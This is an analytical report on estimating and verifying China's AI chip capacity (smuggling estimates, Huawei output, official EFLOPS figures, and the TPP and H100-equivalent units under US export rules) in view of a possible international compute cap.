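Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in the same month, gives a larger estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first started with alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and raised it because many cases never come to light, which gave a median of 530,000. The second calculation multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and gave a median of 700,000.

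The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The known cases would imply two and a half times as many smuggled chips at 10% as at 25%, and less than a third as many at 80%.

Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from the mix of chip models. Epoch AI estimates 23% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more capacity, because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A B200, which is a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100s. An inspector therefore couldn't accurately estimate the capacity of smuggled chips from their number alone.

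These estimates agree partly because they share data and methods. Both build on an earlier study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI counted them as only about 103,000 H100-equivalents in total, because roughly a third were older models. Epoch AI also thanks Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist for feedback on its report.

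### What 2026 has added

Huawei is probably the largest source of new chips inside China in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, nearly double the 2025 total of 800,000. Half will be 950PRs, which use slower memory that is easier to obtain. Another 320,000 will be 950DTs, which have the same processor but faster memory, and the rest will be older 910Cs. Each 950 counts as about half an H100 and each 910C as a little over three-quarters, so the expected output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

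Past forecasts of Huawei's production have been too low. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and called this assumption "very aggressive". Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many. The paper's equally aggressive assumption for 2026, 2 million chips, is a third above Epoch AI's median estimate.

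The Institute for Progress (IFP), also a Washington think tank, has a much lower estimate for 2026. According to the Hudson Institute, IFP expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, like the B200, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Part of the gap could come from the 950PR, which makes up about 380,000 H100-equivalents of Epoch AI's estimate but would be left out of a forecast based on fast memory alone.

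Legal imports have added very little this year. Only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. That could change quickly if Beijing releases the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, which would increase ChinaTalk's count of the chips inside China by a third. A compute cap would also need a rule for stored chips, since they would count toward a cap on ownership but might not count toward a cap on installed capacity.

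In October 2026, IFP estimated that China's whole supply would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, with about 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled. *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the Wall Street Journal, gives these figures. Multiplying the total by these shares gives numbers that can be compared with ChinaTalk's count.

| Origin | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | IFP, end of 2026 |
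|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 0.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Domestic and legally imported | 1.4 million | 2.5 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 4.6 million |

The increase of 1.1 million in domestic and legally imported chips is plausible. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output and the 40,000 H200s account for about 920,000, which leaves 200,000 for the other Chinese makers. That is roughly equal to ChinaTalk's estimate for them in all previous years combined, so they would have had to grow fast. The lower estimate of Huawei's output that the Hudson Institute quotes would leave about 700,000 or more unexplained. The smuggling figure fits Epoch AI's estimate better than ChinaTalk's. If 660,000 H100-equivalents had arrived by the end of 2025, another 350,000 in 2026 would bring the total to 1 million, and fewer would have arrived in 2026 than in 2025.

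IFP also forecast a total of 8.8 million chips for the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. The forecast assumes that earlier trends continue, but the United States has since begun to require licences for large rentals to Chinese companies. The forecast of 6 million chips inside China depends less on that rule.

Several of these organisations want to keep or tighten US export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping them, and IFP has urged tighter limits on rentals, smuggling and legal sales, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to be required to identify their Chinese customers. Epoch AI credits the controls with making it harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete. These views could bias the estimates, but not in one obvious direction. A supporter of controls could be tempted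 to underestimate Chinese production, which would suggest that the controls work, and to overestimate smuggling and rentals, which would suggest that they need strengthening. These errors would partly cancel out in the total.

### China's official figure

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity, the official term for AI computing, at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. An official at a research centre gave the total in November, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). The total at the end of June was 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177% in a year, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

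Neither report gives the numerical precision behind these figures. Because an H100's speed doubles at 8 bits, the September total could mean either of two quantities:

2,592 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.62 million H100-equivalents at 16 bits

2,592 × 10^18 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 1.31 million H100-equivalents at 8 bits

The coverage is also unclear. The total may or may not include private companies' own clusters, smuggled chips, idle chips and Chinese-owned capacity abroad.

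A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, put AI computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit computation, it equals 1.61 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's count, excluding rented chips, is 1.82 million, or 1.37 million without smuggled chips. The official figure falls between the two, as it would if the authorities knew about only some of the smuggled chips. If the figure is for 8-bit computation, it equals only 800,000 H100-equivalents, and the authorities would have missed more than 40% of the domestic and legally imported chips in ChinaTalk's count.

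The later figures also fit better if they are measured at 16 bits. If capacity grew as fast in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, it would reach about 3.0 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. That falls between IFP's estimates for chips inside China, which are 2.5 million without smuggled chips and 3.5 million with them. The industry ministry's target for 2030 is weaker evidence. Its 9,800 EFLOPS would be 9.9 million H100-equivalents at 16 bits but 5 million at 8 bits, and on IFP's forecast China would pass 5 million before the end of 2027.

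The Chinese and outside accounts can be reconciled if rented chips are excluded and the official figure uses 16-bit operations. This agreement makes the accounts plausible but doesn't prove them. ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China ranges from about 1.1 to 3.0 million, so either account could still contain large errors.

The official series also jumps oddly at the end of 2025. The growth rates imply about 1,054 EFLOPS at the end of September, so capacity would have risen by 536 EFLOPS over the next three months. At 16 bits that is 540,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's whole output for 2025 even if all 800,000 of its chips had been 910Cs. In the first half of 2026, growth fell back to about 300 EFLOPS a quarter. New hardware alone probably doesn't explain the jump. The year-end figure comes from a different source, which may count more kinds of facility, or operators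 may have reported older clusters late.

Negotiators would need to settle these definitions before using the official figure as a baseline. A freeze at the September 2026 level would allow China 2.6 million H100-equivalents under one reading and 1.3 million under the other. A cap would also change China's incentives, since at present it can report a high figure to advertise its progress. If the cap were set in proportion to existing capacity, a high figure would also give China a larger allowance. Once the cap was fixed, however, reporting a low figure would leave it more room to grow.

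### Which users hold which chips

ChinaTalk's count sorts chips by origin, not owner, so the evidence on who holds them is patchy. Procurement records show that public institutions still buy some foreign chips, usually in very small numbers. For example, Shanghai Maritime University sought two Nvidia A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). ChinaTalk's list of chip models includes no gaming cards. A cap would need a rule on whether gaming cards count, since they can also run AI models.

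State telecoms operators will probably rely more on domestic chips if China Mobile and China Telecom build the proposed national network, which has a target of an 80% domestic share. That target is for future centres and doesn't show which chips the operators already have. Their existing centres could include many H20s and A800s bought when US rules allowed them.

Large private companies have the most varied fleets. Grunewald reports that Alibaba designs its own accelerators and has rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia from Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese AI developers increasingly use domestic chips but still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

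The company that uses a chip is often not the one that owns it. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer that makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a register of owners would list those servers under the distributor instead of Moonshot. The national total would still be correct, but dividing the cap by owner would give the allowance to the wrong company.

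Rented chips abroad raise the same problem between countries. If the Johor cluster counted towards China's total because ByteDance uses it, and towards Malaysia's because it is located there, the world total would include it twice. Counting chips only where they are located would avoid this and make inspection easier. But it would also let a Chinese company expand beyond its domestic allowance by renting chips abroad, unless the host country had its own cap or limited rentals.

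### What an inspector could confirm

Chip production records would be a good place to start, although factory capacity alone is a poor guide to output. If SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of Ascend logic dies a year, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. That is many times what Huawei needs for 1.5 million chips. Inspectors would need to know how many dies SMIC made, how many worked, and how many became finished chips.

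The supply of high-bandwidth memory gives a tighter limit, because these stacks of fast memory are scarce and each model of chip needs a fixed amount. Epoch AI uses this to estimate how many 910Cs Huawei could still make from its stockpile at the start of 2026. Chinese firms had accumulated about 13 million foreign stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei:

- 13 million × 80% × 16 gigabytes = 166 million gigabytes for Huawei
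- 300,000 910Bs at 64 gigabytes and 610,000 910Cs at 128 gigabytes contained 97 million gigabytes
- with 20% of the memory lost in packaging, making those chips used up 122 million gigabytes
- the remaining 45 million gigabytes, after the same loss, would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 910Cs to allow for smuggled memory, which brings the total to 430,000. It calls its estimate of that memory highly speculative. An inspector with access to Huawei's purchasing and packaging records could replace most of these assumptions with real numbers. This check has a large gap, however, because the 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind found in phones, which is too common to track. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's chips this year and about 43% of their capacity.

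Site visits could confirm where the chips are, starting with the largest centres. Xinhua reports that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. If each had 10,000 chips of average performance for chips inside China, together they would hold only about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of the official total at 16 bits. They may be much larger, but unless they average more than about 66,000 such chips, most of the capacity is in smaller centres. The number of large centres was also 52 in June, although total capacity has since grown by 19%. To publish such totals, the industry ministry or another body must be collecting data from operators or estimating it. Inspectors would learn more from the reports on individual sites than from the national total.

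Even one company's chips can be hard to count. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia audited the company late that year at the US government's request. Nvidia knew what it had sold and where the chips were supposed to be, but it found only about 86,000 of them. Grunewald reports that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia listed as visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

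The dispute also affects the national estimates. The 50,000 missing chips account for 111,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China, but if Nvidia's later count is right, a large part of the evidence for smuggling disappears. There is also newer evidence of smuggling. According to Grunewald, The Information reported that one intermediary had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of those chips are already included in the other cases.

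Trade records provide a check that doesn't require access to buildings. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the largest case on Epoch AI's list, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The records don't show which chips the servers contained, so the gap gives inspectors a reason to ask questions but doesn't establish how many chips China has.

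The larger figure comes from China's own customs data. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so owners have less reason to hide them from the Chinese government than from the US government. They would have more reason to keep chips off a register shared with American inspectors, because serial numbers could lead US prosecutors to the suppliers, and owners might lose both the chips and the means of getting more. An agreement might have to rule out using the register for prosecutions, which the United States would find hard to accept.

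Electricity use would reveal large undeclared clusters more easily than small ones. Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion worth of AI servers would need more than 100 megawatts, a load that few sites could conceal. But one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At the same rate of consumption, 200 chips need about a quarter of a megawatt, which would not stand out in an office building or a factory. A cluster of that size would still be more than ten times the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s.

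If China declared every domestic and legally imported chip in ChinaTalk's count but none of the smuggled ones, the register would total 1.37 million H100-equivalents. It would omit a quarter of the capacity inside China by ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling, a third by Epoch AI's, and half by the high end of ChinaTalk's range.

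## Peak speed as the common unit

Most estimates of China's computing power, like US export law, convert different chips into one unit using peak performance, the highest number of operations per second listed in a chip's specification. The two common units are total processing performance (TPP) and the H100-equivalent (H100e). Both can be calculated quickly from the specification sheet, but they treat precision differently, so Nvidia's B300 counts as 2.3 H100s in one unit and 3.4 in the other.

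### How to calculate TPP and H100-equivalents

TPP comes from US export rules:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824 on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 on 8-bit numbers. The two figures match apart from rounding because halving the bit length doubles this chip's speed. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Under the rules, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and a chip's TPP is the total across all its processing units.

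The H100-equivalent uses a single precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's:

H100e = peak 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that major AI labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training and inference. It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The choice of reference chip doesn't affect comparisons, because counting in H20s instead would multiply every total by 6.7.

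Nvidia's H20 peaks at 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

- TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H100e = 296 ÷ 1,979 = 0.15

Huawei's Ascend 910C peaks at about 760 trillion on 16-bit numbers and has no native 8-bit floating-point mode. For this chip Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead:

- TPP = 760 × 16 = 12,160
- H100e = 760 ÷ 989 = 0.77

Both units count dense operations, meaning that the chip performs every multiplication. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and makers sometimes advertise the higher "sparse" speed that results. For an H100 at 8 bits, the sparse figure is 3,958 trillion operations per second (TOPS), twice the dense one. According to Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), a model needs extra work in training to benefit from sparsity and tends to lose some accuracy. An agreement would have to specify dense or sparse speed, because dividing a dense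 figure for the 910C by a sparse figure for the H100 would halve the Chinese chip's factor.

### Specifications and disagreements

Nvidia publishes detailed specifications, but for several Chinese chips the best evidence is indirect. ChinaTalk's count implies an average factor for each maker, and multiplying that factor by 1,979 gives the 8-bit speed it is based on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University collected specifications for the Ascend 910B from Huawei's documents and from those of more than 20 server products. Epoch AI gives the B300's 4-bit speed, which IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts at three times the chip's 8-bit speed.

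The table gives dense speeds in trillions of operations per second. The 16-bit speeds of the B300 and the Ascend 950 are assumed to be half their 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TPP | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | None | 2,368 | 0.15 | ChinaTalk |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 15,832 | 1.00 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 2.27 | Epoch AI, IFP |
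| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | No floating-point mode | None | 4,480–6,400 | 0.28–0.40 | CSET |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 750–790 | No floating-point mode | None | 12,000–12,640 | 0.76–0.80 | IFP, Council on Foreign Relations |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.51 | Epoch AI |
| Cambricon | 250 | 513 | Not known | 4,000–4,100 | 0.25–0.26 | Council on Foreign Relations, ChinaTalk |
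| Hygon | Not known | 329 | Not known | 2,630 | 0.17 | ChinaTalk |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Not known | 297 | Not known | 2,380 | 0.15 | ChinaTalk |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | Not known | 255 | Not known | 2,040 | 0.13 | ChinaTalk |

The two ends of the 910C's range come from comparisons with the H200. IFP says the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C, which puts the 910C at 750 trillion operations per second. The Council on Foreign Relations says the 910C has 80% of the H200's TPP, which gives about 790 trillion.

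CSET's formula for Ascend chips suggests where the difference may come from. A chip's arithmetic circuits sit in repeated blocks called cores, and its clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second:

peak speed = 8,704 operations per cycle per core × number of cores × clock speed

One version of the 910B runs at 1.8 billion cycles per second. At that speed, 48 cores can perform 752 trillion operations per second and 50 cores can perform 783 trillion, so a difference of only two cores may explain the gap between the published estimates.

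CSET itself rated the 910C much lower, at about 0.38 H100-equivalents. Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the best 910C and later 24, so CSET concluded that Huawei had reduced the chip to the level of a 910B. But the 910C contains two logic dies, and the later documents may have listed the cores on only one of them, in which case the chip has 48. For the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count, using 0.80 instead of 0.76 adds 26,000 H100-equivalents to the total, while using 0.38 instead of 0.76 removes about 250,000.

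The 910B's range is wider because the name covers at least four models, with peaks from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. ChinaTalk's average factor of 0.34 falls in the middle. If all 600,000 of China's 910Bs were the slowest model, they would count as 170,000 H100-equivalents, and if all were the fastest, as 243,000. An older "Ascend 910 B" is a version of the first-generation chip from 2019, so a register entry reading "910B" could refer to either generation, and inspectors would need full model numbers.

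The evidence on Cambricon is more consistent. The Council on Foreign Relations puts its best chip, the Siyuan 590, at 80% of Nvidia's A100, or 0.25 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's figures for the company work out to 0.26. Alibaba's factor is exactly 0.15, about the same as the H20's, so it may come from a rounded comparison with that chip rather than from a specification sheet.

Even Nvidia's factors are not entirely settled. Epoch AI's factor of about 2.5 for the B200 implies an 8-bit speed of roughly 4,950 trillion operations per second, more than the 4,500 trillion in the table for the newer B300. This is probably because Nvidia sells these chips in several kinds of server, and the chips run faster in those that supply more power.

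### How precision changes the count

The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers (13,500 ÷ 2,000), but only 4.5 times as fast on 8-bit numbers (4,500 ÷ 1,000). The lead is larger at 4 bits because going from 8 bits to 4 triples the B300's speed but only doubles the 950's.

For the same reason, the B300's TPP changes with bit length, from 36,000 on 8-bit numbers to 54,000 on 4-bit numbers. US rules use the higher figure, which is 3.4 times the H100's TPP, although the B300 counts as only 2.3 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow either 16-bit speed or TPP as the measure of capacity. A cluster would pass the 16-H100 threshold with eight B300s if measured by 16-bit speed, but with five if measured by TPP.

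A chip without an 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point mode can still run a model that uses those formats by storing the numbers in the short format and calculating in a longer one. IFP describes H100s and H200s running 4-bit models this way, with 4-bit storage and 8-bit arithmetic. This saves memory, but the arithmetic is no faster than in the longer format. A 910C running an 8-bit floating-point model has to calculate in 16-bit, so its peak stays at about 760 trillion operations per second while the H100's doubles to 1,979 trillion. The 910C's factor therefore falls from 0.77 to 0.38.

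| Chip | 16-bit model | 8-bit floating-point model | 4-bit model | By TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 6.82 | 3.41 |

(All figures are relative to an H100, which runs 4-bit models at its 8-bit speed.)

Whether Huawei's newest chip counts as an improvement even depends on which of these factors is used. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C and suggested that Huawei might be struggling to make advanced chips in China. That comparison is correct for 16-bit work, on which the 950 is about a third slower, but the 950 is about a third faster on 8-bit floating-point work and 2.6 times as fast on 4-bit work. Huawei seems to have designed it for the shorter formats that AI developers increasingly use.

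Integer formats complicate the comparison further. Older chips such as the A100 and the Ascend 910 series process 8-bit integers, which are evenly spaced, at about twice their 16-bit speed. Floating-point numbers are easier to use in training because they cover a much wider range of sizes. Epoch AI accepts either format in its database, so a chip that doubles its speed on 8-bit integers gets the same factor as it would from a comparison of 16-bit speeds. If an agreement accepted only floating-point formats and required 8-bit speeds, the 910C's factor would be 0.38, and about half the capacity of China's largest group of domestic chips would go uncounted.

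The choice of precision can also change the size of a whole year's production. By Epoch AI's method, Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents. Measured on 4-bit models, the year's 950s would count for twice as much and the 910Cs for half as much, and the total would be about 1.25 million. In a comparison between countries, the effect can be even larger. IFP estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 on 8-bit speeds, and 49 times as much if it counted the 4-bit speeds of Nvidia's newest chips. (IFP assumed that Huawei's chips had no 4-bit mode, which was true until the 950.)

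The 8-bit speed is probably the fairest single measure for now. In December 2025, IFP knew of no frontier company that trained large models in a way that benefited from the higher 4-bit speed, although some had begun to use 4-bit formats for inference. But an agreement might last for years, and an 8-bit measure would understate newer chips if developers moved to shorter formats. TPP avoids this problem by counting the format that gives a chip its highest score, whether or not anyone uses that format. If an agreement capped both countries, China might well prefer TPP, because it raises the count for the B300 and leaves the count for Huawei's chips unchanged. The B300 is common in American data centres and can enter China only by smuggling.

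### The US threshold of 12 million TPP

A US rule from November 2026 already uses a single unit to add up different kinds of chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). US controls had not covered such rentals before. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

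Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that serves certain foreign companies above a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November and that BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

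In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This is about 47 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. The same calculation for other chips gives very different numbers.

| Chip | Approximate number for 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 222 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 950–1,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 1,880–2,680 |
| Cambricon | 2,930–3,000 |
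| Hygon | 4,560 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 5,040 |
| Nvidia H20 | 5,070 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 5,880 |

The rule controls advanced chips that fall under US export law, so the figures for Chinese chips illustrate the unit and not a legal limit on Chinese data centres. For a mixed fleet, the calculation is a weighted sum. A foreign data centre that provided 400 H100s and 2,500 H20s to Chinese customers would have an aggregate TPP of:

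400 × 15,832 + 2,500 × 2,368 = 12,252,800

That is just over the threshold, although neither group of chips would exceed it alone.

The rule counts "linked" data centres together to stop operators from dividing a large cluster into small ones. According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 400 H100s each have about 6.3 million TPP apiece, so each would stay below the threshold if they were independent, but linked they would exceed it with a combined 12.7 million. On the same logic, an operator with ten unlinked sites could offer Chinese customers up to 757 H100s at each, or 7,570 in all. A national cap would not have this gap, because it would count every site in the country, linked or not.

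The threshold applies to the computing power that a data centre provides to the listed companies, not to its total capacity. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without a licence. But TPP is a rate, so it doesn't reflect hours of use. If a Chinese company rents 1,500 H100s for half of each day, it is unclear whether the data centre provides 23.7 million TPP or 11.9 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

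The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media companies, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The exemption is hard to check by counting hardware, because the same chips can run a recommendation system and later train a language model.

An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came closer to a national cap. It set a quota of 790 million TPP on advanced chip exports to each of a large middle group of countries, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government. China was in the most restricted group and received no quota. The quotas limited new imports and did not count chips that a country already had or made itself.

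The quotas also left out some imports. According to BIS guidance on the rule, a company with a special authorization had its own allocation, which did not count against the quota of the country where it built the data centre. Chips exported under an ordinary licence did count. A country could therefore import more computing power than its quota. The US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it.

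### Is peak speed objective?

One argument for using peak speed as a treaty unit is that anyone can look it up, but the published number comes from the chip's maker. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that it uses each chip's advertised TPP, as the manufacturer defines it, in its comparisons. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Chinese chips can perform as specified.

Huawei advertised a peak of 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the first-generation Ascend 910 and 400 trillion for the 910B. CSET attributes half of this gain to a faster clock and a quarter to additional hardware in each core. The remaining quarter, 20 trillion operations per second, appears to come from a change in what Huawei counted.

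Each Ascend core has a matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, and one or two smaller vector units, which work on lists of numbers instead of grids. Huawei counted only the matrix units in the 910's peak speed but counted both kinds for the 910B. By the newer method, the 910's peak would have been 340 trillion operations per second, so the improvement was about 18%, not 25%. Huawei may have had a good reason for the change, since CSET found that programmers apparently could not use the 910's vector units for machine learning.

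Counting vector units makes a modest difference, but one large enough to argue over. They account for about 6% of the first chip's peak by the newer method. If the share is similar in later chips, excluding vector units would lower the count for China's 910Bs and 910Cs by about 41,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement could settle this in one sentence by defining which circuits count. The US definition of TPP already does this by covering all the processing units on a chip.

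Changes to a chip that keeps the same name are harder to deal with. CSET believes Huawei reduced the active cores in one 910B model, the 910B1, from 25 to 24, which would lower its peak by 4%, to 384 trillion, at the same clock speed. Huawei's documents also appear to contain mistakes. They list a clock speed of 1.65 billion cycles per second for the 910B3, but its stated peak of 313 trillion fits 1.8 billion. For the 910B4, some documents give 1.5 billion cycles per second and others 1.65 billion, a 10% difference in peak speed.

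Makers often sell chips with some cores disabled, because a chip with a few faulty cores still works. CSET thinks the 910B may have 32 cores on the die, of which only 20 to 25 work well enough to use. Or Huawei may have designed a smaller die with fewer cores. The difference would matter to an inspector who suspected that the owner could switch disabled cores back on. A 910B3 with 20 active cores counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents, and with all 32 it would count as 0.51. Faulty cores are useless, and makers usually disable cores permanently, but inspectors would want evidence that the disabled cores were faulty and that the owner couldn't switch them back on.

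The same question arises for the H20, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as a degraded H200. An inspector who counts it as 0.15 H100-equivalents assumes that nobody can restore the other 0.85.

Since a cap would reward low factors, a chipmaker might also understate a chip's peak speed. It could limit the clock speed in software, declare the lower peak and remove the limit after the inspection.

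The best reply to these objections is to test the chips, which the United States already requires for exports to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether an exporter may ship chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as the H200, to China. Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the specifications in the licence application, including their TPP. The laboratory must have no financial interest in any party to the sale, and it chooses a representative sample from each batch to test. The exporter must also explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch, which would cover disabled cores. The rule also limits memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, so officials don't rely on TPP alone.

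A sample can be small even when the fleet is very large. Suppose 5% of the chips in a batch are faster than declared. The chance that a random sample of n chips misses all of them is 0.95^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59. This is true whether the batch contains 10,000 chips or a million. If only 1% of the chips were faster, the sample would need about 300. The main practical difficulty is making the sample random, since inspectors would need to choose chips from working data centres rather than accept a box the owner had selected.

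Testing for a cap would be harder in one respect, because inspectors would need to know a chip's maximum speed, and a speed test, such as timing a large matrix multiplication, shows only that the chip can go at least that fast. Poor software or a hidden clock limit could make a chip look slower than it is. Inspectors could also estimate an upper limit from the hardware by opening a few chips, counting the cores and finding the highest clock speed at which the chips remain stable. If the two results agreed, the chips could have little hidden capacity. Huawei would have to reveal some design details to foreign inspectors, which it might resist more strongly than the count itself.

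Another advantage of peak speed is that it depends only on the hardware, not on the user's skill. Epoch AI cites measurements in which two software frameworks, running on the same Nvidia system, differed almost fivefold in how much text each chip generated per second. If a chip's factor depended on such results, a company that improved its software would use more of its allowance without adding any chips, and a government could lower its national count by showing inspectors badly written programs.

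But users of weaker software would then get less from each unit of their allowance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its TPP is about 80% as high. If that is right, a Chinese user with an allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents could fill it with 1,250 910Cs and get the work of about 750 H100s.

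## Memory and connections between chips

Even perfect software cannot bring a chip to its peak speed on every task. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and on some tasks it spends most of its time fetching. Two chips with the same peak speed can therefore do very different amounts of work in the same time, and a chip with a lower peak is sometimes faster than one with a higher peak.

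### How memory limits speed

An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) to and from its memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Whether this memory bandwidth is enough depends on the workload's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte of data it moves. A chip can't exceed its peak or work on data that has not arrived, so its speed has a simple upper bound:

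speed ≤ the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On 16-bit numbers, the H100's arithmetic and memory limits meet at about 295 operations per byte (989 ÷ 3.35). Memory bandwidth limits any workload that does fewer operations per byte, leaving some of the arithmetic circuits idle, while more bandwidth wouldn't help a workload that does more, because arithmetic is then the limit. The blogger kipply's *h100 inferencing* puts the meeting point at 333 for the H100, presumably from slightly different specifications, and at 208 for the older A100. The newer chip therefore needs more operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits fully used.

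Running a language model involves both situations. The model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it can fetch each parameter once and use it thousands of times. In the second stage, decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters again for every token.

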